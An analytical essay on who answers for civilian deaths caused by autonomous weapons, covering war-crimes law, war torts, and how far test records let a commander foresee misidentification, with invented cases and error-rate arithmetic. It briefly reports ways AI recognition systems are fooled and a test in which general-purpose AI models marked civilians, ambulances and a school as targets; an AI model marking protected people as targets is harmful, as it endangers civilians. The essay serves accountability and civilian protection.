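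The grower's death is an accident, provided that the commander had a good reason to include the greenhouse in the search area. If she could have left it out without giving anything up, she was careless. She could not have known about this fault, but she could have known that a complicated weapon probably has undiscovered faults. Keeping the weapon away from buildings protects people from those faults too.

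### Who answers for the greenhouse

By Himmelreich's definition, the grower's death falls into a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. A competent pilot would not mistake a greenhouse for a tank, so a pilot who bombed one would be responsible, and on that comparison there is a gap. But a pilot whose instruments falsely showed a tank might be as blameless as the commander, in which case there would be no gap. The answer depends on whether one compares the pilot with the whole weapon or only with the software that acts on the sensor readings. Either way, the greenhouse case is a more realistic candidate for a gap than Sparrow's vengeful aircraft, because it requires only an obscure fault.

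Matthias would say that nobody had enough control over the weapon to be responsible. Himmelreich would hold the commander responsible for exposing people to a risk, but would not blame her. Wood's position is less clear. He now says that users have authored every outcome they bring about through such weapons, but in an earlier article, quoted by Heller (2023), he lists malfunctions "which are outliers" among the things "for which responsibility need not be assigned". The earlier view is more plausible here. Heller also quotes Vincent Müller, who thinks that a principle allowing no responsibility gaps is "untenable in practice".

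Champagne and Tonkens would punish the commander if she had agreed beforehand to take the blame. Taddeo and Blanchard would not let her agree to that for a lethal weapon. Kiener's answer suits the case best. The commander can owe it to the family to explain what happened and to help prevent it from happening again, without deserving punishment.

Ignorance is an excuse only until somebody reports what happened. Heller describes autonomous weapons as having a "predictable unpredictability", and argues that an operator who kept using one after it had behaved unexpectedly could hardly plead ignorance. A commander who has heard about the greenhouse and launches the weapon beside another one is taking a known risk.

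### Intent and knowledge at the International Criminal Court

A commander can be reckless without being a war criminal. Prosecutors need an offence that covers what she did, and they must prove the state of mind it requires. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

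The word "will" matters because the commander who sends one weapon among three tanks and twelve farm machines takes an 80 per cent risk of hitting a farm machine, but does not know that it will happen. If she sends three weapons and each attacks a different vehicle, the chance that all three pick tanks is 3/15 × 2/14 × 1/13, or about 0.2 per cent, so at least one is practically certain to hit a farm machine.

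*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accepts practical certainty of civilian deaths as a form of intent under both the Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I. If adding two weapons makes civilian deaths practically certain, the commander may have legally intended deaths that she would otherwise only have risked.

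Many legal systems in continental Europe recognise *dolus eventualis*, a state of mind in which a person foresees that harm is likely and goes ahead, accepting the harm or not caring about it. A commander who thinks "if drivers die, so be it" has this state of mind. One who knows harm is likely but hopes it won't happen may be only reckless, since recklessness does not require her to accept the harm.

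ICC judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 covers *dolus eventualis*. In *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, Badar (2009) recounts that a pre-trial chamber read it into the article in January 2007, in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. In September 2008 the same chamber declined to rely on it in another Congolese case. In 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case described the required foresight as virtual certainty. According to Bo and colleagues, many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness, but whether it covers *dolus eventualis* is still disputed.

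Even a lower standard might not cover many people who use these weapons. The international lawyer Marta Bo, the report's lead author, argued in a 2021 article that the court could apply *dolus eventualis* only in specific circumstances. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises her reasoning that autonomy changes the conditions in which people think about a target, which affects whether they have the required state of mind. An operator who trusts the machine's assessment of a target may never form a clear idea of the risk. This reasoning does not excuse the commander at harvest time, who knows the risk from reading the manual and seeing the fields.

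### Recklessness under Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". Under the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, this word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. According to its digest of the judgement, wilfulness "incorporates the concept of recklessness, whilst excluding mere negligence". The tribunal's appeals judges confirmed this in the case of Pavle Strugar. In a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, they held that an attack on civilians is wilful if the attacker directs it against them deliberately or recklessly.

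The launch at harvest time might therefore be a war crime under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute, which requires intent. An attack made with that intent can be a crime under the Rome Statute even if it harms no civilians, whereas the protocol requires that the attack cause death or serious injury. If the weapon happened to hit a tank and nobody else was hurt, the commander would escape this charge under the protocol, however reckless she had been.

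Neither treaty fits the case well, because the commander is attacking tanks with a weapon that cannot single them out, not trying to hit farmers. Bo (2022) raises the problem in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with the example of a weapon that is set to attack a tank but hits a bus full of civilians. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime of attacking indiscriminately in breach of the rule of distinction. The Yugoslavia tribunal and, more recently, the ICC have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this awkward because an attack on civilians ordinarily involves an intention to hit them, whereas an indiscriminate attack is not aimed at anything in particular.

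If a commander on the loop watches the weapon turn towards the bus and does nothing, prosecutors would have to show that failing to stop an attack can count as launching one. The protocol obliges states to punish serious breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so. But the negotiators of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what follows from that. In most legal systems, prosecutors would also have to show that she could have intervened.

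Under either treaty, negligence is not enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions is not a crime in itself. The commander who left the manual in its box would probably face at most a charge under her own country's law or military discipline. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently. They say disregarding a weapon's manual could be an example of negligence, but warn that automation bias and confusing displays could make negligence hard to prove.

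They also point out that using a weapon outside the circumstances its manual allows can help to prove intent or knowledge. Together these rules give officers a reason not to read the manual, because an officer who reads the warning about harvesters and ignores it is more exposed to a war crimes charge than one who never opens the manual. An army can remove much of this incentive by making officers sign for the warnings before they receive the weapon.

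In the greenhouse case no individual is criminally liable, because people cannot intend or knowingly risk what they could not foresee. Bo and colleagues think states should work out which accidents better testing or training would have made foreseeable. The commander may assume that the people who tested the weapon and wrote its manual did so in good faith.

### Honest mistakes by soldiers

Human Rights Watch says that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability for harm done by fully autonomous weapons, and that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability. Heller replies that criminal law already lets soldiers' mistakes go unpunished, so the lack of liability is a reason for a ban only if autonomous weapons would make more mistakes than soldiers do.

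In one of Heller's examples, a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank. In another, a drone operator kills mourners at a funeral because he takes them for Taliban fighters. Heller says that neither is guilty of a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent, because someone who makes an honest mistake lacks the required intent, knowledge or recklessness. Such mistakes are common. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan.

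Heller also doubts that the large number of people behind an autonomous weapon will protect the guilty. Suppose a weapon kills a group of policemen because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who activated it may not have known about this limitation, but the programmer who tested its object recognition may have. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. Involving more people makes it more likely that one of them knew. This is a fair point about hidden test results, but it does not apply to the greenhouse case, where nobody knew.

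Bo's reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She draws on the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an air strike can avoid feeling responsible for civilian deaths. The analyst may feel the commander pressed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes he acted on good information. Calling the deaths a mistake can hide failures throughout the system that caused them.

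She also argues that nobody can neatly compare human errors with machine errors, because most military AI works alongside people. Programmers choose the examples that the software learns from, the software shapes what an operator sees, and the operator's error may be the last in a series. Armies also have few statistics on how often people misidentify targets. Bo worries that courts will blame whoever was nearest to the incident. In some aviation accidents, investigators kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. She expects trials to depend increasingly on which risks the accused could foresee, but when she wrote, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such a system.

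Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison. He would require a state to show that its weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do in the kind of combat where it plans to use the weapon. Weapons may meet that standard soon at sea, but in a dense city that may be decades away, if it ever happens. He does not return to the question of accountability.

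Heller's argument works against a ban on autonomous weapons that is justified only by unpunished mistakes, but it is a poor reason to leave the law as it is. If a soldier can kill mourners through gross negligence without committing a war crime, lawmakers could criminalize gross negligence, whichever weapon the soldier used.

Error rates also don't show whether a mistake will be repeated. If one soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, the next soldier may not, but every copy of the anti-tank weapon has the greenhouse fault. A hundred commanders could launch it on the same night before anyone learns of the first death. Heller could fairly answer that engineers can also correct every copy at once, which no army can do with its soldiers. But that only helps if someone reports the fault and the army stops launching the weapon until it is fixed.

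### War torts

A finding that nobody is guilty leaves the grower's family without compensation. In a 2016 article, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that the state should be accountable for serious violations of humanitarian law, and pay for them, even if no individual were guilty. She called these violations "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. War crimes trials would continue alongside this system.

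In *War Torts* (2022) she went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, whatever weapon they used. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* quotes her as writing that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap".

A state already owes reparation if it breaks international law, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state always remains responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects through the commander who authorises the launch. For weapons that could rewrite their own rules, the article suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state. But in the greenhouse case, the family would still have to show that the state broke a rule, and the commander took every precaution the law requires. Bo and colleagues say it is hard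 to establish when an unintended incident amounts to a breach. Under Crootof's 2022 proposal, the family could claim without showing one.

War torts would also make an army pay for the additional deaths if it launches ten times as often because the weapon is cheap, even if every launch was responsible. Judging launches one by one leaves this problem out. The defence ministry would then have a financial reason to look for the greenhouse fault. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and Sparrow would still object that a treasury cannot answer for a death as a person can. The biggest obstacle is that states would have to agree to the scheme and accept someone else's decisions on claims, and those that expect to launch the most autonomous weapons would have the most to pay.

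### Rethinking the reasonable commander

In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, law professor Chris Jenks describes a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. He asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for a human and unreasonable for an AI system. If the commander knows what happened, sends both out again, and they hit more wrong buildings, her criminal liability depends on what was reasonably foreseeable. That may be hard to judge for the first strikes, but not for the later ones, since she already knew about the earlier mistakes. Jenks notes that by the time the commander receives the AI system, other people have already set its risk tolerance, and that she might have chosen differently.

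Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think this test becomes impossible to meet when AI-enabled systems carry out the tasks. They propose asking instead whether the commander acted reasonably. To make that test fair, they would require armed forces to teach commanders how to operate a system and in what circumstances, surroundings and levels of risk they may use it. Enough officers would need this training for a commander's peers to be able to judge her decision.

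They would also introduce "acquisition accountability". If an approved weapon causes an objectively foreseeable violation of the law, the officials who reviewed and bought it would face criminal liability rather than the commander.

A commander can find out whether the weapon confuses harvesters with tanks and whether anyone is harvesting. Those facts settle most cases, so "impossible" is too strong. But Jenks and Roff are right that judging what is reasonable requires a body of experience. The first captain to receive the anti-tank weapon has no experienced colleagues to compare herself with, so a court would have little to judge her by except the manual and common sense.

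The standard could also become too lenient if courts base it on what officers usually do. If half the officers in a brigade launch autonomous weapons over working farms, a court may conclude that doing so is reasonable. The court should instead ask what a trained officer who took the farmers' lives seriously would do.

Acquisition accountability would hold responsible the tester who hid bad results and the officials who approved the weapon without looking for such results. But it places too little responsibility on the commander when she could also foresee the harm. If the officials approved the weapon with a clear warning about harvesters, and she launched it at noon during the harvest, she cannot shift the blame to them.

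## What testing can tell a commander before launch

A trained officer who takes the farmers' lives seriously will want to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing. Most accounts of responsibility assume she can find out. Himmelreich expects armies to test their weapons and pass on the results, Wood requires her to foresee the range of possible outcomes, and a court will ask which risks she knew about. All three rely on the knowledge condition, and how far she can meet it depends on what the testers did and how closely their test range resembled the place where she plans to launch.

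### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a weapon performs its intended task under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the weapon will do in a given place and time. The two can differ, as with the anti-radiation missile, which destroys radars. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood explains that the missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot tell military transmitters from civilian ones. If a commander fires it where the strongest source is civilian, it will probably hit that source. The missile would have followed its rule reliably, and anyone who knew the rule could have foreseen the result. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user.

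A machine can also work perfectly while its user has little idea what it will do next. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone never fails, the people who launch it cannot know which way it will turn, because they do not know the tunnels. That is harmless if the drone only draws a map, but if it carried a grenade and attacked anyone it found, they would not know whom it might kill. Successful tests in other tunnels, however many, would not show whether civilians were sheltering in these.

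A commander can learn more about the weapon from testing and more about what it will encounter from reconnaissance. The greenhouse fault was harder to find because it depended on both the weapon and its surroundings. A reconnaissance drone could have photographed the greenhouse and the generator, but nobody knew how the weapon would respond to the two together.

Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that software can fail in more untested ways when its surroundings are more varied. Planners can make roads easier for self-driving cars by adding clear signs and removing clutter, but armies can rarely do the same for a battlefield unless they control it almost completely. A commander gets some of the same benefit by choosing a small search area and a short timer, which limit what the weapon can encounter.

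### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers fly the anti-tank weapon over 300 farm machines and it attacks none of them. Let p be the chance that it attacks any farm machine it examines. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an attack is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask how high p could be before a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

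p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n unless n is small. For 300 trials the limit is about 1 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only rates above about one farm machine in 100. A weapon that attacked one in 200 would still have a 22 per cent chance of getting through all 300 trials without a mistake.

Short trials prove very little. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a human-drawn map. One success with no failures rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The Ukrainian procurement trial required two hits in three attempts, so a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. It could also pass without anyone learning whether it would avoid hitting a tractor. Such a trial is a sensible way to decide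 which drones to test further, but it is weak evidence for a commander launching one near a village.

A test record with a failure can be better than one without. One attack on a farm machine in 300 trials puts the limit at about 1.6 per cent, while no attacks in 50 trials puts it at 5.8 per cent. So "no failures in testing" means little unless the commander knows how many trials there were.

She also needs to know what the trials tested and under what conditions. Three hundred passes over the same harvester on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, because software that recognises the machine once in that light will probably do so every time. And 300 successful attacks on tanks are no evidence of how the weapon will respond to harvesters.

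### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The calculation assumes that the next farm machine will resemble the ones in the trials. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns*, a second UNIDIR report, that armies cannot always expect an autonomous system to do as well in the field as it did in tests. Conflict is harsh and changeable, and people will try to deceive the system, so it will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

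Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video demonstration from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article points out that soldiers can watch for an error found in testing, but if testing missed it, they have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over.

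Testers may not know where to look for such errors, because software can fail on things that no human would find confusing. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat. Image classifiers classified it as an elephant, although people could still see a cat. A tester would naturally check how the weapon responds to a harvester shaped like a tank, but the weapon might be more likely to attack an ordinary harvester with an unusual coat of mud.

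The enemy can make a weapon fail more often than it did in testing by choosing what it encounters. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance system. Some somersaulted towards it and others hid under a cardboard box, according to Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Kwik explains that an attacker has to find only one weakness, while the defender can guard only against weaknesses already discovered. If the enemy learned that the anti-tank weapon attacks generators behind wet greenhouses, soldiers could set up generators across the district to draw the weapon away from their tanks. A mistake that testers might have seen once in ten thousand trials would then happen on most nights.

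Old results also lose their value when the software changes. The Pentagon's directive, which Kwik quotes, requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Officials still have to decide what counts as substantial. Kwik thinks critics often exaggerate how much changing a few of a neural network's internal numbers affects a system's behaviour. That is probably right for most updates, but the 300 clean trials tested the old version, and the only way to be sure about the new one is to repeat them. If a weapon keeps learning during a mission, nobody can repeat the trials in time.

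### The same weapon in two districts

A weapon with constant error rates can still be safe in one place and dangerous in another. In this invented example, engineers have added a camera to the anti-tank weapon, which now attacks 98 per cent of the tanks it examines and 2 per cent of the farm machines. The commander sends enough weapons to examine every vehicle in the district once.

The weapons treat 98 per cent of vehicles correctly in both districts, and a manufacturer could truthfully call them 98 per cent accurate in either, but the share of their hits that are mistakes differs greatly. In the first district, which has 50 tanks and 5 farm machines, they hit on average about 49 tanks and 0.1 farm machines, so roughly one hit in 500 is a mistake. In the second, which has 5 tanks and 100 farm machines, they hit on average about 4.9 tanks and 2 farm machines, so about 29 per cent of hits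 are mistakes.

The commander could require a closer match before the weapon attacks. Suppose this reduces the rate for farm machines to 0.5 per cent, but also the rate for tanks to 80 per cent.

| District | Setting | Tanks hit | Farm machines hit | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tanks, 5 farm machines | Standard | 49 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50 tanks, 5 farm machines | Strict | 40 | 0.025 | 0.06% |
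| 5 tanks, 100 farm machines | Standard | 4.9 | 2 | 29% |
| 5 tanks, 100 farm machines | Strict | 4 | 0.5 | 11% |

In the first district, the stricter setting lets nine more tanks through and protects almost nobody. In the second, it lets about one more tank through and spares one or two drivers. A manufacturer could not choose one setting that is right for both districts, because the right setting depends on how many tanks and farm machines are in each.

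By the same arithmetic, a clean record gives a commander only limited reassurance. After 300 trials without a mistake, the true error rate might still be 1 per cent. At that rate, weapons at the standard setting in the second district would hit about one farm machine for every five tanks.

### Wood's case for judging the user, the weapon and the setting together

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle that works well in a temperate forest may jam more in a tropical one, more again in a swamp and most of all in a sandy desert. But a trained marine who keeps sand out of the rifle and clears it from the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory.

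Wood also concludes that we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons, because people prepare, launch and maintain autonomous weapons. On the farmland, the commander would ask whether she would hit fewer farmers with the autonomous weapon than with artillery. Critics often compare the machine's ability to identify targets with a human's instead.

The same weapon produced very different results in the two districts, which supports Wood's view. His comparison with a rifle fits less well when nobody can reach the weapon after launch. A marine finds out at once that a rifle has jammed and can clear it, but a commander can use her skill only before she launches such a weapon. Two months of training with it may not help her avoid the greenhouse fault if she does not know about it.

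Wood's view also makes testing more demanding. If reliability varies across three kinds of terrain, four seasons and two levels of training, there are 24 combinations to test. Dividing 300 trials evenly among them leaves 12 or 13 for each, and completing that many without a failure rules out only failure rates above roughly 20 per cent. An army could run thousands more trials. It could also test a few combinations thoroughly and forbid using the weapon in the rest, which would fit Wood's idea that test results should guide where and how people use a weapon.

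Some of the people most worried about military AI also think testers should examine the whole team of people and machines. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) is mainly about software that recommends targets to humans. It argues that a model's benchmark scores reveal little about how it will perform when tired people have seconds to check its advice, and that tests should cover the model, its data and displays, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) likewise urges armies to pay less attention to the model's reliability and more to how well people and machines work together.

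Wood disagrees with Shoker and Dorsey about what to do when nobody has run such a test. Wood thinks a competent user can allow for a weapon's limitations. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, so that the public does not have to wait for evidence of harm. Their rule protects the farmers better on the first night in a new district if the alternative is safer. But if the commander would otherwise fire artillery across the same fields, and nobody has estimated how many farmers that would kill, demanding proof only for the new weapon could leave the farmers worse off.

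### Whether anyone can test a learning system enough

A more radical objection is that no amount of testing is enough for software that learns from examples. Nobody has written down the rules it follows, and Kwik holds that nobody can predict its behaviour for every possible input. Kwik quotes a US Air Force report that found "simply too many possible states and combination of states" to test each one. Swarms are even harder to test, because many machines following simple rules can behave unpredictably as a group.

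Miller thinks this ignorance calls for the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back from a potentially harmful technology when they know too little about what it may do. But he also thinks unpredictability is a matter of degree, and he would accept some under restricted conditions.

Nobody can test everything, but the calculation for clean trials doesn't require testers to do so, or even to understand the software. Similarly, a pollster can estimate how a country will vote without asking everyone or knowing why people vote as they do, provided that the sample resembles the voters. Wood makes a related point about assault dogs, which can be reliable even though nobody fully understands them.

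A neural network's opacity also makes it harder for testers to say how far their results apply beyond the conditions they tested. If a gun fires at anything above a set speed, an engineer can be confident that the object's colour makes no difference. But nobody can be sure that mud, frost or new paint makes no difference to a neural network until somebody has tried it. Armies also have less experience with neural networks than with dogs, and copies of a network all share the same faults, while dogs do not.

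Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. A simulator could run that many, but only with the objects and weather its makers thought to include. An army can make testing easier by approving the weapon for only one kind of terrain, at certain hours and in certain weather, because testers can then concentrate on those conditions.

Kwik accepts that some faults will appear only in use, and proposes that armies keep assessing a weapon after deploying it. In Kwik's imagined case, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern in the region's traditional clothing from one angle. Testers had tried typical local dress, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar deaths, and each commander may think the incident in her own platoon was a freak accident.

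Suppose, for example, that ten platoons each fly 30 missions and the drones kill a civilian by mistake on 2 per cent of them. More than half of the platoons will see no such death, and most of the others will see only one. An officer who collects all ten sets of reports will find about six deaths in 300 missions, and may notice that all the victims were wearing the same kind of clothes. This is why Kwik wants reports to pass between neighbouring units as well as up to headquarters. Commanders could then stop using the drones near local people before identifying the pattern or the angle.

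A commander can learn from earlier launches only if someone checks for civilian deaths afterward. Kwik notes that assessments after a strike mostly cover whether it hit the target and seldom record harm to civilians. If a weapon sends back no pictures and nobody visits the field, a hundred launches without a reported mistake don't show that the weapon made none. Better reporting would still leave a moral problem, because the first people to die supply the information that protects the rest. An army can reduce this problem by first using a new weapon where there are no civilians, but using it over empty trenches will teach the army little about whether it would strike a harvester.

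### Recognition errors in tests from 2025 and 2026

Field data on autonomous weapons are scarce, partly because few weapons carry out every step of an attack on their own. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukraine helps drones recognise and follow targets but typically does not find, select and attack them independently. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of software, or from systems that advise humans.

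Steckler reports that the best object detectors for the small computers a small drone can carry perform roughly 30 per cent worse in tests than their laboratory versions. This figure compares test scores and is not the share of objects a drone would misidentify. A commander should not accept a laboratory result for a weapon that carries a smaller version of the program. Steckler adds that detectors are reasonably good at recognising familiar categories of military equipment and people. Telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one, or a fighter from a civilian, depends on context and still requires more sophisticated models.

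Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) examined general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. The company built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, placed almost 200 camera views in it, and asked models to mark targets in pictures from attack and observation drones. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In real satellite images of Minab in Iran, many models marked a primary school next to a military complex as a target. An American strike on that school in February 2026 had killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

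Vals AI tested whether models would agree to help, not how accurately they identified targets, and most of its drone pictures were artificial, so its results give no error rate that a commander could use. The results do show that a program can find people and vehicles in a picture but fail to exclude those the law protects. A test that counts only tanks found and tanks missed would not reveal this failure.

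A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI could also reduce misidentification. It describes systems that look for passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack when they detect one. Such a safeguard could save civilians, but it needs its own trials to find out how many it misses in fog or at night.

Public evidence that AI has made air strikes safer is weak. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early American use of AI in targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but many other things can change during an air campaign, so the rise does not show that AI caused the harm. Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon statement that new tools cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. That figure measures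 speed, and a commander would still need to know how many civilians the faster check missed.

### The evidence to ask for

Much of what a commander needs would fit on two pages if her headquarters asked the testers for it in advance:

1. How many farm machines, ambulances, wounded soldiers and other protected people and objects the weapon examined in trials, and how many it attacked. An overall accuracy score can hide this.
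2. How many different machines, places, seasons and kinds of weather the trials covered, and which of them resemble the district where she will launch.
3. Which version of the software the testers used, on what hardware, and whether they repeated the trials after the last update.
4. What happened when people tried to fool the weapon, and which tricks the enemy is now using.
5. Who operated the weapon in the trials, and whether her own crews have had the same training.
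6. What other units have reported, and after how many launches somebody checked the ground for civilian casualties.
7. How often crews using the available alternatives have hit civilians in similar conditions.

The last item will often be missing because armies keep few statistics on their soldiers' mistakes. The commander can still compare the weapons roughly, for example by asking how wide an area a barrage would cover and who lives there.

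When the commander plans the attack, she should use the upper limit on the error rate from the trials, not the number of mistakes the testers saw. After 300 trials without a mistake, she should allow for the weapon attacking one farm machine in 100. At that rate, if reconnaissance counts 40 machines at work, the chance of hitting at least one is 33 per cent, assuming that the weapon examines them all and that its mistakes are independent. If the machines differ from those in the trials, the danger may be greater, and she cannot say by how much. She cannot improve the software that evening, but she may be able to wait until the drivers have gone home.
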